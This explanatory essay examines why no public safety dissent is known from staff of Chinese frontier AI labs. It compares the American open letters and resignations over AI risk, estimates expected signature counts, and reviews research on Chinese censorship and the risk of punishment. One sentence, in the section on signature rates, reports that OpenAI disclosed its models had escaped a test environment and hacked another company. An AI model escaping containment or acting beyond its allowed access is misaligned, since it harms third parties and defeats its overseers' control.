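# Why no public safety dissent has come from inside Chinese frontier AI labs

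## What safety dissent is, and which companies are compared

Frontier AI labs are companies, or units of companies, that train general-purpose AI models near the highest current level of capability. Most are American or Chinese. Staff of the American labs, including Google DeepMind's researchers in London, have signed open letters, resigned with public warnings and spoken to the press about the dangers of what they build. Searches up to early December 2026 found no comparable public act by current or former staff of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot or their Chinese rivals. Such acts may still have occurred, because a post that a few hundred people read before it disappeared from a Chinese platform would probably leave no trace that a search from abroad could find.

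Safety dissent means a public objection, by current or former staff, to the dangers of the AI that their own company or industry builds. The term excludes internal memos and complaints about pay, hours or copied work. It includes objections to dangers narrower than catastrophic risk, which is the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. For example, an engineer who resigns over autonomous weapons is dissenting on safety. This broad definition matters for the comparison with China because some of the best-known American cases are only partly about catastrophe, or not about it at all.

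### Letters, resignations and whistleblowing

An open letter is usually the least risky way to object, because signatories share the risk and some letters let them withhold their names. It needs an organiser, enough names (or senior enough ones) to attract notice, and an addressee who can grant the request. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the large letter of July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

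It is less clear whether letters and petitions change what a company does. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former researcher there, recalls that Google had already ignored a large petition about its contracts with US immigration agencies. He guessed that it would also ignore a hundred ordinary research engineers quitting. He thought AI talent was concentrated in a few people, so ten whom Google could hardly replace might have more influence than a larger group, and one might be enough. He then spent months trying to persuade Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to be that person. Dean did sign a court brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report that Google employees' part in the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, but the company still signed its own Pentagon deal.

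Resigning with stated reasons is a greater sacrifice, because the person loses a salary, possibly unvested shares, and perhaps the goodwill of later employers. It combines the two responses to an objectionable organisation that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up). Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which not everyone in his position would have.

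A resignation also needs an audience, and the size of that audience depends little on the argument. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in 48 hours, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because by September 2026 the American public had turned against data centres, and attention then drew more attention. Without a receptive public, or a platform that spreads the post, the same resignation might pass for an ordinary job change.

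Whistleblowing, the disclosure of inside information about danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, the press or the public, is the form of safety dissent that exposes a person most, because it can breach a confidentiality agreement and invite retaliation. To work, it needs evidence, a recipient able to act on it or publish it, and some legal protection for the source. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explained why that protection was weak even in the United States. Ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity, and many of the risks it raised involved none.

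### The American and British record

*A Right to Warn* appeared on 4 June 2024 with thirteen signatures. TIME counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind; six of the thirteen were anonymous. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, and the only serving employee to sign openly was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The letter named human extinction among the possible harms, but its four demands were about the freedom to speak:

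- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation through a person's vested pay;
- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent body;
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

"Pacing the Frontier" opened two years later, on 28 July 2026, with 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list captured that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200.

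thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the short statement in full. The signatories note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warn that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The signatories argue that society may need to gain time, but that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

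Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not call for any company to slow down now, which made it easy to sign, even for doubters. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

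It also made the letter easy for employers to accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. An Anthropic engineer who signs the same request as her chief executive is hardly objecting to her employer, so most of this was not dissent in the strict sense. Meta is a partial exception. On the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", so the 62 signatories there took a somewhat different position from his. Nearly a quarter of all the signatories stayed anonymous despite this official support. Some may have wanted only to avoid public attention, but it suggests that not everyone felt free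 to sign openly.

The July letter is a poor test of Chinese opinion. It petitions the US government, which an engineer in Hangzhou has little reason to do and some reason to avoid. The four best-represented employers account for all but 18 of the launch signatories, and at least ten of those 18 worked at Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon, so at most eight could have worked at Chinese labs. The letter's critics immediately brought up China. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Signs that staff at Chinese labs share the signatories' worries would bear directly on his question.

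The resignations of 2026 are closer to actual dissent, though they differ considerably. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left on 9 February with a long letter saying that "the world is in peril". He attributed the peril to a series of interconnected crises, including AI and bioweapons, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) called the letter cryptic and noted its heavy use of Rilke and William Stafford. The letter is a vague objection to what Anthropic was building.

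Turner's case is far more specific and does not concern loss of control. He announced in July that he had left Google DeepMind because Google had agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI on terms that, in his view, set no binding limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Before leaving, he gathered about 250 signatures on an internal petition and wrote a 25-page counterproposal, which reached DeepMind's chief executive and then stalled with senior policy staff. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

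Coxon and Bilal Chughtai left over catastrophic risk itself. In early September, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The response from researchers still at Anthropic may be the sharpest contrast with China. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and had no reported plans to resign, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for the problem, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and two more Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account, as Lichtenberg reports.

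Chughtai, a London-based safety researcher at Google DeepMind, posted his resignation on 14 September, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), which reproduces the post. He wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out, but that he was optimistic about navigating AI safely if the companies coordinated, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. Both men had signed the July letter under their own names about six weeks before announcing they were leaving.

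This record contains little whistleblowing. The headline of Mills's article calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared it would come under pressure to do so. Turner's essay is closer to whistleblowing because it describes how Google handled internal objections to a contract it never announced to its staff, but he withheld most of the petition's text and the details of his lunch with Dean. A fair comparison should not hold Chinese engineers to a standard of disclosure that their best-known American counterparts did not meet.

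### The Chinese developers

Four of the Chinese developers are young companies that do little besides AI. Each employed on the order of hundreds of people around the start of 2026. All four have released leading models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, at first funded it with High-Flyer's money. Its R1 model made it famous abroad in January 2025. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai internationally, began in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, also listed in Hong Kong that month. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, was founded in 2023, and its investors include Alibaba.

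The other three developers are units inside internet groups that each employ roughly 100,000 people or more, so a group's headcount is a poor guide to the size of the team that trains the models. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company listed in New York and Hong Kong, houses the Qwen team, which has published the weights of many models but kept some of the largest closed. ByteDance, the privately held company behind Douyin and TikTok, builds the Doubao models in a unit called Seed. Its flagship models are closed, but it has released some smaller ones. Tencent, the Hong Kong-listed owner of WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models and has published some of them.

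The smaller a lab is, the less can be inferred from an absence of public dissent there. thezvi cites a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the July signatures with LinkedIn headcounts totalling 26,259 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. About 4% had signed, ranging from 1.9% at Google DeepMind to 9.8% at Anthropic. The four resignations described above amount to roughly one for every 6,500 people at the three companies. At the same rate, a lab of 500 would have a publicised safety resignation about once in thirteen years, whereas a letter as popular as the July one would collect about twenty signatures there.

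These rates are crude. LinkedIn counts include sales and support staff, other people also left over safety in 2026, and dissent clusters in safety teams, which some labs have and others may not. Still, the absence of a dissenter like Coxon at DeepSeek alone is almost no evidence. The absence of any such person across seven developers over several years is somewhat stronger evidence, and the absence of any collective statement is stronger still, although two of the employers approved the American one.

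### Five explanations

Staff of Chinese labs may share the worry but keep quiet because they fear punishment by their employer or the state. They may lack the savings, alternative jobs and supporting organisations that allow researchers in San Francisco or London to quit. They may not expect the systems they build to cause catastrophe, and so have nothing to suppress. They may believe that the state, not the company, decides what AI is for, so a public appeal against their employer would be misdirected. Or they may already be raising concerns through academic, company and state channels, where outsiders do not recognise them as dissent.

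All five explanations can be true at once, even of one person. Suppose an engineer thinks the danger is real but distant, has a mortgage, and has a former professor who advises a ministry. Each of these is a mild reason not to post anything, and together they may be enough even if none is strong. Evidence for one explanation therefore doesn't necessarily count against the others.

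## What staff of Chinese labs have said in public

News searches in Chinese and English, up to early December 2026, found no letter, resignation or disclosure over AI risk by anyone below the top leadership of a Chinese frontier lab. One chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a DeepSeek researcher told a government-organised conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society. An anonymous comment on an American newsletter may have come from someone at a Chinese lab.

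### Search results

A search of Chinese-language news from 1 September 2026 onwards for researchers who had resigned over AI risk found only people who had left Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, Liu (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai on Coxon and two people who left for METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. One was Josh Engels, from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, who put the probability of losing control of AI above 20%. The other was Joe Benton, who had led Anthropic's work on how people could supervise AI smarter than they are, and who said he wanted to inform the public from outside.

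Another Chinese search for joint letters by AI staff, from 1 July 2026 onwards, found only the American one. *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (Zhang, 2026) reported 1,178 signatures and described the letter's request accurately.

Chinese outlets were evidently free to cover safety dissent, at least by Americans. ifanr's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) mentioned possible human extinction in its headline and quoted Coxon, Hubinger and others at length. A reporter on such a story has an obvious reason to look for a Chinese example. Neither Liu nor Zhang gives one, although a reporter who knew of one might not have felt able to print it.

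The English search on resignations returned only one statement by an employee of a Chinese lab, a blog post by a DeepSeek engineer. According to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*, the post attacked Anthropic and OpenAI and defended DeepSeek's approach.

These searches were fairly narrow. Both Chinese ones covered only mid-2026 onward, so they would miss an older case unless a later article mentioned it. They also covered only news, so they would miss a post on a Chinese platform that no outlet reported.

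Staff do resign from Chinese labs, and the press reports it. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relies on the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, counts more than 100 senior engineers and executives who left leading internet firms within a year. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed unit alone, and roughly 30 went to Tencent. The other destinations it lists are start-ups, rival labs and traditional industries that want to adopt AI. The recruiters it cites point to a cooling in foundation-model work and a boom in applications.

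OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다* describes three of the best-known departures, which follow the same pattern. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, announced his departure in March 2026, the day after he learned of a plan to split his team by function. His first essay afterwards was about how models should reason while acting in the world. Wang Yunhe, who led Huawei's Pangu models, left the same month to found a company that builds AI agents, after concluding that the contest over base models was almost over. Gu Quanquan left ByteDance in June after three years. OhmyNews attributes his exit to ByteDance's failure to commercialise his team's work on protein structure, though it says his short farewell post mostly looked back on his career.

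None of the three is reported to have cited the dangers of AI. But people do not always give their real reasons for leaving, and a founder raising money has an incentive to sound positive. Senior departures are also somewhat weak evidence about dissent among staff as a whole. Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic and Chughtai was a research engineer. The Chinese business press might not have covered the exit of someone equally junior at Moonshot or Tencent.

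### Chen Deli in Wuzhen

On 7 November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen beside the chief executives of five other technology companies. DeepSeek rarely appeared in public, and its founder had not done so since meeting Xi Jinping that February. According to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report, Chen said that AI would help people in the short term, could threaten jobs within five to ten years, and could take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He said society would then face a "massive challenge" and technology companies would have to act as its defenders. He said he was extremely positive about the technology but added, "I view the impact it could have on society negatively."

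tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Job Losses, Calls for Public Whistle-blowers*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report, adds some important details. Chen was standing in for Liang Wenfeng. He reaffirmed that DeepSeek was trying to build AGI (which the article defines, loosely, as AI that matches a well-educated adult) and said it would not be alarmist to call such systems dangerous to society. He also said that slowing or stopping was unrealistic because profit drives the industry, and that one could even measure the success of the AI revolution by its replacing most human jobs.

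The "whistle-blowers" in that headline are AI companies, which Chen asked to warn the public about which jobs would disappear first. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* also reports this request. Chen did not suggest that employees should disclose anything about their employers.

Chen's speech comes fairly close to safety dissent but does not qualify, because he did not object to anything. Its topic fits the definition, which covers dangers such as mass unemployment. But he spoke for the company, restated its goal, and dismissed the idea of slowing down. The same standard excludes most of the Anthropic staff who signed the July letter alongside their chief executive.

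Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, noted that Chen's speech touched "a topic Beijing has spent years trying to bury". Chen gave it on a stage the government had provided, which makes it harder to believe that nobody at a Chinese lab can publicly call AI dangerous. But he spoke as an official delegate with his company's protection, which an engineer posting on her own account would not have.

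### Zhang Peng and the superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a short statement whose signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely, and strong public support. This is a far more radical demand than the July letter's request for tools.

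The Future of Life Institute later counted which current staff of eight AI companies had signed:

| Company | Current staff who signed | Corporate leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | none |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | none |
| OpenAI | 4 | none |
| Meta | 0 | none |
| xAI | 0 | none |
| DeepSeek | 0 | none |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | none |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1 | Zhang Peng |

Only one of these eight companies, a Chinese one, had a leader who signed. By signing, he publicly endorsed stopping superintelligence. He fits the literal definition of safety dissent, because he works at a frontier lab and publicly objected to what his industry is trying to build.

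Still, Zhang's signature is a poor counterpart to a resignation or a staff letter, because he runs the company. He has no employer to defy and could order Zhipu to change course. He went on leading the company, which tech360.tv notes has its own plans for powerful AI systems. Signing may also have required little sacrifice, since a worldwide prohibition would bind the leading American labs first. He may still have been sincere. At most, his signature narrows the premise to the claim that searches have found no public safety dissent from Chinese lab staff below the chief executive.

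His signature and that of Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, also show that people in China could sign the statement and that at least some of them knew of it. The 2025 statement is therefore a better test of Chinese staff's willingness to speak out than the July letter, which was addressed to a foreign government.

### A comment under Nathan Lambert's essay

In spring 2026 Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, toured Chinese labs with other analysts. In his essay about the trip, *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published by Interconnects, he thanks people at Moonshot, Zhipu, Qwen, Meituan, Xiaomi, Ant Ling and 01.ai, and admires their engineering culture.

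A reader who claimed to be "currently working at one of the labs you mentioned" disagreed in the Interconnects comments. The reader wrote that rivalry between Chinese labs was real and that people had probably chosen not to show it to a visitor. The more serious objection was that building superintelligence takes people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", who understand society, politics and morality as well as science. The reader wrote that in practice these wider perspectives are "often overwhelmed by a pure engineering mindset and also by power".

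If the commenter works at a Chinese lab, this is the closest thing to safety dissent by an ordinary employee that the searches found. The comment is public, concerns the industry's fitness to build superintelligence, and contradicts a flattering account. But nobody has verified the commenter's identity, and the comment names neither a lab nor a specific danger. "Power" could mean the state, senior management or rank. The comment is therefore only weak evidence that such opinions exist inside Chinese labs. An anonymous post accusing Huawei's Pangu team of copying a rival's model falls outside the definition of safety dissent.

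### What the searches could miss

Besides deleted posts, the public record also lacks any complaints that researchers make to colleagues in closed WeChat groups. Even public posts can be hard to check from abroad. In the comments under Lambert's Interconnects essay, one reader linked to an article about the trip on the WeChat account of QbitAI, a popular Chinese AI outlet. Another could not open the link, and a commenter claimed that the article had been banned. No one in the thread offered evidence of a ban, and links often break for ordinary reasons, but an outsider can't easily tell which happened.

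Visiting the labs doesn't solve the problem. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, which describes the same tour, warns that its sources at each lab were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The Beijing News presented the tour as having shown foreign experts that China could produce innovative breakthroughs. An employee with doubts about safety would be very unlikely to raise them on such an occasion.

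English-language reporting is selective too. Turkish and Indian news outlets covered the DeepSeek engineer's post even though it was in Chinese, presumably because it compared Anthropic to Nazi Germany. A sober paragraph about inadequate testing would probably have received less coverage.

Staff of Chinese labs can reach foreign audiences. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose author also joined the tour, describes interns in their mid-twenties, most of them still doctoral students, as doing much of the work at the leading labs. They are constantly online, especially on X, and can discuss technical topics in English without much trouble. A safety objection posted there would have a good chance of being noticed. But their internships last only a year or two, so an intern who loses faith in the work can wait for the contract to end and go back to university, which would not be recorded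 as a resignation.

### How many signatures should there have been?

Whether zero signatures is surprising depends on how many a lab of a given size would produce if its staff signed as often as their American counterparts. If each of *N* employees signs independently with the same small probability *p*, the expected number of signatures is λ = *Np*, and the chance that nobody signs is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−λ).

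Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed 15 signatures to the 2025 statement. We have no reliable headcount for October 2025, so we assume the three companies had 15,000 staff, somewhat more than half of the 26,259 in Trask's LinkedIn count from July 2026. That gives one signature per 1,000 staff. If DeepSeek had 200 employees, the expected number of signatures at the same rate would be 0.2, and the chance of none would be e^(−0.2), or 82%.

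The result does not depend much on the assumed American headcount. With 10,000 people in the three companies, the chance of no signature at DeepSeek falls to 74%, and with all 26,259 it rises to 89%. On any of these figures, one would expect no DeepSeek staff to have signed the statement even if they were as worried as staff in San Francisco and as free to say so. At Zhipu, with an assumed 800 employees, the expected number of signatures is 0.8, and one person signed.

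Alibaba Cloud's lack of signatories is harder to judge. It is unsurprising if only the few hundred people who train Qwen count, but if the whole division counts, with perhaps 10,000 employees, we would expect ten signatories, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, had no signatories either. Even if they employed only 4,000 AI staff between them, the chance of that at the same rate was under 2%. So signing rates differ greatly between employers within one country, and a low rate at Alibaba wouldn't necessarily have a specifically Chinese cause.

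Nine months later, 62 people at Meta signed the July letter. Signatures from Anthropic staff rose from 6 to 533, and those from OpenAI staff rose from 4 to 330. These companies had grown, but by far less than eightyfold. The circumstances differed mainly in that the July letter made a much milder request, which two employers supported, and that OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The lack of Meta signatures on the earlier statement was therefore very weak evidence of how many of its staff were worried, and the same is true for DeepSeek, which also had none.

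The July rates lead to a very different answer:

| Rate applied | Signatures per 1,000 staff | Lab of 200: expected number | Lab of 200: chance of none | Lab of 500: expected number | Lab of 500: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement, three American labs (15,000 staff assumed) | 1 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.5 | 61% |
| July 2026 letter, Meta (75,000 staff assumed) | 0.8 | 0.17 | 85% | 0.41 | 66% |
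| July 2026 letter, Google DeepMind | 19 | 3.8 | 2% | 9.5 | 1 in 13,000 |
| July 2026 letter, three American labs | 40 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 20 | under 1 in 100 million |

The row for Meta is a useful check because the company's chief executive was openly hostile to talk of doom. Most Meta staff do not work on AI, which lowers its rate of public dissent. Still, the row shows that a large American employer can have a rate so low that, at the same rate, silence from a small lab would be normal.

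The tiny probabilities in the bottom row also depend on people signing independently, which is unrealistic. People sign because a colleague asked them to, or because their manager already has. When signatures cluster like this, or when the underlying rate varies from lab to lab, labs with no signatures become much more common. If the expected number of signatures varies between labs according to an exponential distribution with mean λ, the chance of none is 1/(1 + λ). For a lab of 200 at the July rate, that is one in nine instead of one in 3,000.

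No Chinese employer appears among the launch signatories in akrolsmir's copy of the list. Signing does not appear to have been limited to staff of American companies, since the list includes an anonymous employee of Mistral, which is French. Staff of Chinese companies may have signed after launch day, but the searches did not cover later names.

But Chinese staff had little reason to petition Washington. In response to the letter, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to "work led by the U.S. government, alongside other labs" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). We would expect eight or twenty signatures from Chinese staff only if a letter of equal appeal had circulated in their labs, addressed to someone in Beijing and with some support from management. The searches found no sign of such a letter, so Chinese staff had no chance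 to sign one.

Some American signatories of the July letter would have welcomed a public statement from staff at Chinese labs. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote in his comment on the letter that coordination becomes possible once people in both China and the US see that people in the other country also think AI must slow down.

The same formula can be applied to resignations. Engels, Benton and the four departures already described make six at the three American labs in 2026, or one per 4,400 people. If we also assume that the seven Chinese developers together had 5,000 people working on models, the expected number of publicised safety resignations at that rate is 1.1 a year, with a 32% chance of none. If foreign observers would notice only half of them, the chance of seeing none rises to 56%.

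The lack of collective statements is what needs explaining. In a year when more than a thousand people at American labs signed a single request, no group of staff at any of the seven Chinese developers is known to have written its own.

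## The view that staff fear punishment

Political risk in China is greatest for people who organise others, so fear of punishment would explain the lack of joint letters better than the lack of individual remarks. An engineer who thinks her lab's work is dangerous might say so to friends, or in a comment under a newsletter, but never ask colleagues to sign a letter. The main difficulty is that most evidence about punishment concerns people outside AI labs, so we have to infer what would happen to lab staff.

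Suppose she drafts a letter asking the government to slow the race to superintelligence, gathers signatures at three labs and posts it on WeChat. Several things could follow:

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the post | Censors routinely remove posts by ordinary users | They would treat a staff letter about AI as mobilisation |
| Loss of the account | Sites block accounts because of what their owners post | The organiser would lose hers |
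| Report to the authorities | Platforms report selected users | A lab employee would be among them |
| Pressure through the employer | Labs depend on a regulator's permits | Officials or nervous managers would lean on her |
| Dismissal | Nothing specific to safety objections | The whole step |
| Police summons | Police summoned a doctor who had warned colleagues about an outbreak | They would do the same over AI |
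| Limits on travel | Some AI staff at private firms need approval to go abroad | Officials would withhold approval to punish speech |

Only the evidence on travel concerns technology workers directly, and the reported purpose of those limits is to protect technology, not to punish speech.

### Which posts censors remove

King, Pan and Roberts (2013) wrote the best-known account of Chinese censorship, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*. They downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then compared the posts censors removed with those that stayed up, in 85 topic areas. Criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies, even when vitriolic, did not make removal more likely. Censors instead removed posts that represented, reinforced or encouraged collective action, whatever opinion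 the posts expressed, including posts that praised the government but concerned a protest.

According to the theory, censors notice a burst of posts on some topic, identify the event behind it, and remove the whole burst if they judge that the event could mobilise people. This is much easier than judging each post separately. The government also has a reason to leave ordinary criticism up, because it reveals which local officials are making people angry.

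Studies of this kind miss some censorship, because many sites review posts before publishing them and researchers cannot download a post that never appeared. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including 97 leading blogging sites that carried 87% of the country's blog posts. Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 unique posts, all written by hand. Each post either supported or opposed the government, and concerned either a current collective action event or a policy or scandal that people were discussing but not organising around. The researchers assigned these combinations to accounts at random and used the same keywords in the versions they compared.

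The study used four collective action events: protests around the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire, a village revolt over farmland taken for a golf course, a clash in Xinjiang that killed 24 people, and an album by the dissident artist Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment. Writing about one of these events, rather than an event without collective action, raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the writing supported or opposed the government had no consistent effect on censorship. Across twelve events, six of the estimated effects were slightly above zero and six slightly below.

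Sites in the experiment also automatically held 40% of submissions for review and never published 63% of those, so about a quarter of all submissions were blocked before publication. But this automatic review accounted for almost none of the extra censorship of posts about collective action, because keyword filters are crude and human censors correct the filters' mistakes, usually within about a day. A carefully worded letter might therefore get past the software and still be removed by human censors.

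A petition that collects signatures in public has to stay online for more than a day. The American letter of July 2026 already had 1,134 signatures when it opened, but a Chinese organiser who copied this approach would have to recruit signatories privately first, probably in chat groups that her employer or the platform could monitor.

### A lone remark and a joint letter

If the theory is right, censors should usually leave alone a researcher who writes on her own that AI could kill everyone, because her post, however alarming, doesn't call on anyone to act. They should be more likely to remove a letter from staff at several labs, even one that praises the government's safety policy, because it shows that people at rival companies can act together and encourages others to join them.

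The 2014 paper makes this prediction less certain. Its definition of a collective action event requires a protest or organised crowd offline, a person who has organised such action before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that has led to protest. It also reports that censors did not remove posts about collective action that took place only online. On a literal reading, censors might leave up a letter that engineers sign from their desks. The prediction is more certain for a letter that hints at a strike or a gathering, or whose organiser has a history of protest.

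For an ordinary petition, the prediction relies on the looser wording in the 2013 study, that censors also try to prevent collective activity that "may occur in the future". Whether they would see a letter about AI this way is a matter of judgement. The four events in the experiment are poor guides, because three involved protests on the ground and the fourth a famous dissident. A petition by well-paid professionals looks much less threatening, and Chinese scientists published a joint condemnation of the gene-editing of babies in 2018.

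The 2014 results help explain why Chinese outlets could report on the July letter and the American resignations. Censors also did not remove posts about collective action outside mainland China. The coverage of Coxon and his colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how censors would treat a similar group in Hangzhou.

*Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) disputes the 2013 study's conclusion that censorship aims to defuse collective action rather than silence dissent. Official consultation is one reason for caution about that conclusion. A government that has asked for comments on a policy has a reason to leave critical replies up, but it may not tolerate unsolicited criticism.

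*Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, describes a rival view that the Party "tends to ban news that directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime". On that view, even an engineer posting alone could be at risk, because saying that a government-approved company is endangering everyone's lives implies that the government has failed to protect them.

The experiment is also 13 years old. It took place in the middle of a period, from 2012 to 2014, when the leadership centralised its control over the internet and closed channels for public deliberation. Its finding that censors tolerated criticism is probably the most outdated. There is less reason to think they have become more tolerant of organising.

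A more basic limitation is that both studies measured whether posts disappeared, not what happened to the people who wrote them. The accounts in the experiment belonged to researchers, who had no Chinese employer who could receive a complaint. Even if a post stays online, the person who wrote it can get an unpleasant phone call, and an engineer with a career to protect would worry about that call rather than the post's removal.

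### From the post to the person

Losing an account is the mildest personal consequence. King and colleagues describe how sites can block an account from publishing anything more, based on its current and earlier posts. A full block on WeChat would be a considerable nuisance, because people also use the app to make payments and talk to colleagues.

A report to the authorities would be more serious. In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) studied how social media companies decide which users and content to report to the government. They found that content matters less than people commonly think, and that control often focuses on who is posting. The state permits a fair amount of open debate on social media. If identity matters this much, a named researcher at DeepSeek is probably in a different, though not necessarily worse, position from an anonymous user who makes the same argument.

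Pressure through the employer may be the most plausible step, because it would not require officials to do anything. Lingua Sinica notes that the major labs depend on the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for permits to operate their models in China. It cites one late-night conversation in which the CAC was described as relatively hands-off so that the industry could develop. Companies still seemed to assume that they should do as much as possible before they got "a tap on the shoulder". A public letter from staff about uncontrollable AI could make the regulator step in sooner, so a manager would have a good reason to stop the letter without being asked.

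King and colleagues found a similar arrangement in social media. The authorities can close a private site, but they more often put general pressure on its leaders. People who worked in the system were very uncertain about where the limits were. The researchers suggest that this vagueness may sometimes help the government, because it is easier to keep people away from "a fuzzy line than a clearly drawn one". An engineer unsure of the limits might give up on a letter that the authorities would have tolerated.

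Dismissal is a plausible punishment, but it would be hard to document. A company that wanted to remove an organiser could describe her departure as part of a reorganisation, and she might accept that description to find another job. To outsiders, her departure would look like an ordinary job change in an industry where people often switch employers.

The best-known precedent for a police summons is the case of Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan. In January 2020 police summoned him and had him sign a reprimand for warning former classmates in a WeChat group about a SARS-like illness. The authorities later withdrew the reprimand. Li was a professional who gave a safety warning only to a closed group, so he did less than our engineer would be doing. But he was warning about an outbreak already under way in the city, and the local police would probably find a letter about superintelligence less urgent.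 They would have stronger legal grounds to act if the letter revealed how a lab builds or tests its models, because China's national security and secrecy laws are broad.

### Travel restrictions on AI staff

According to The Decoder, Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States, but did not ban them from going. It was worried about data leaks, technology theft and poaching. Some engineers at private AI firms also had to report foreign travel plans to the authorities, though they did not necessarily need permission.

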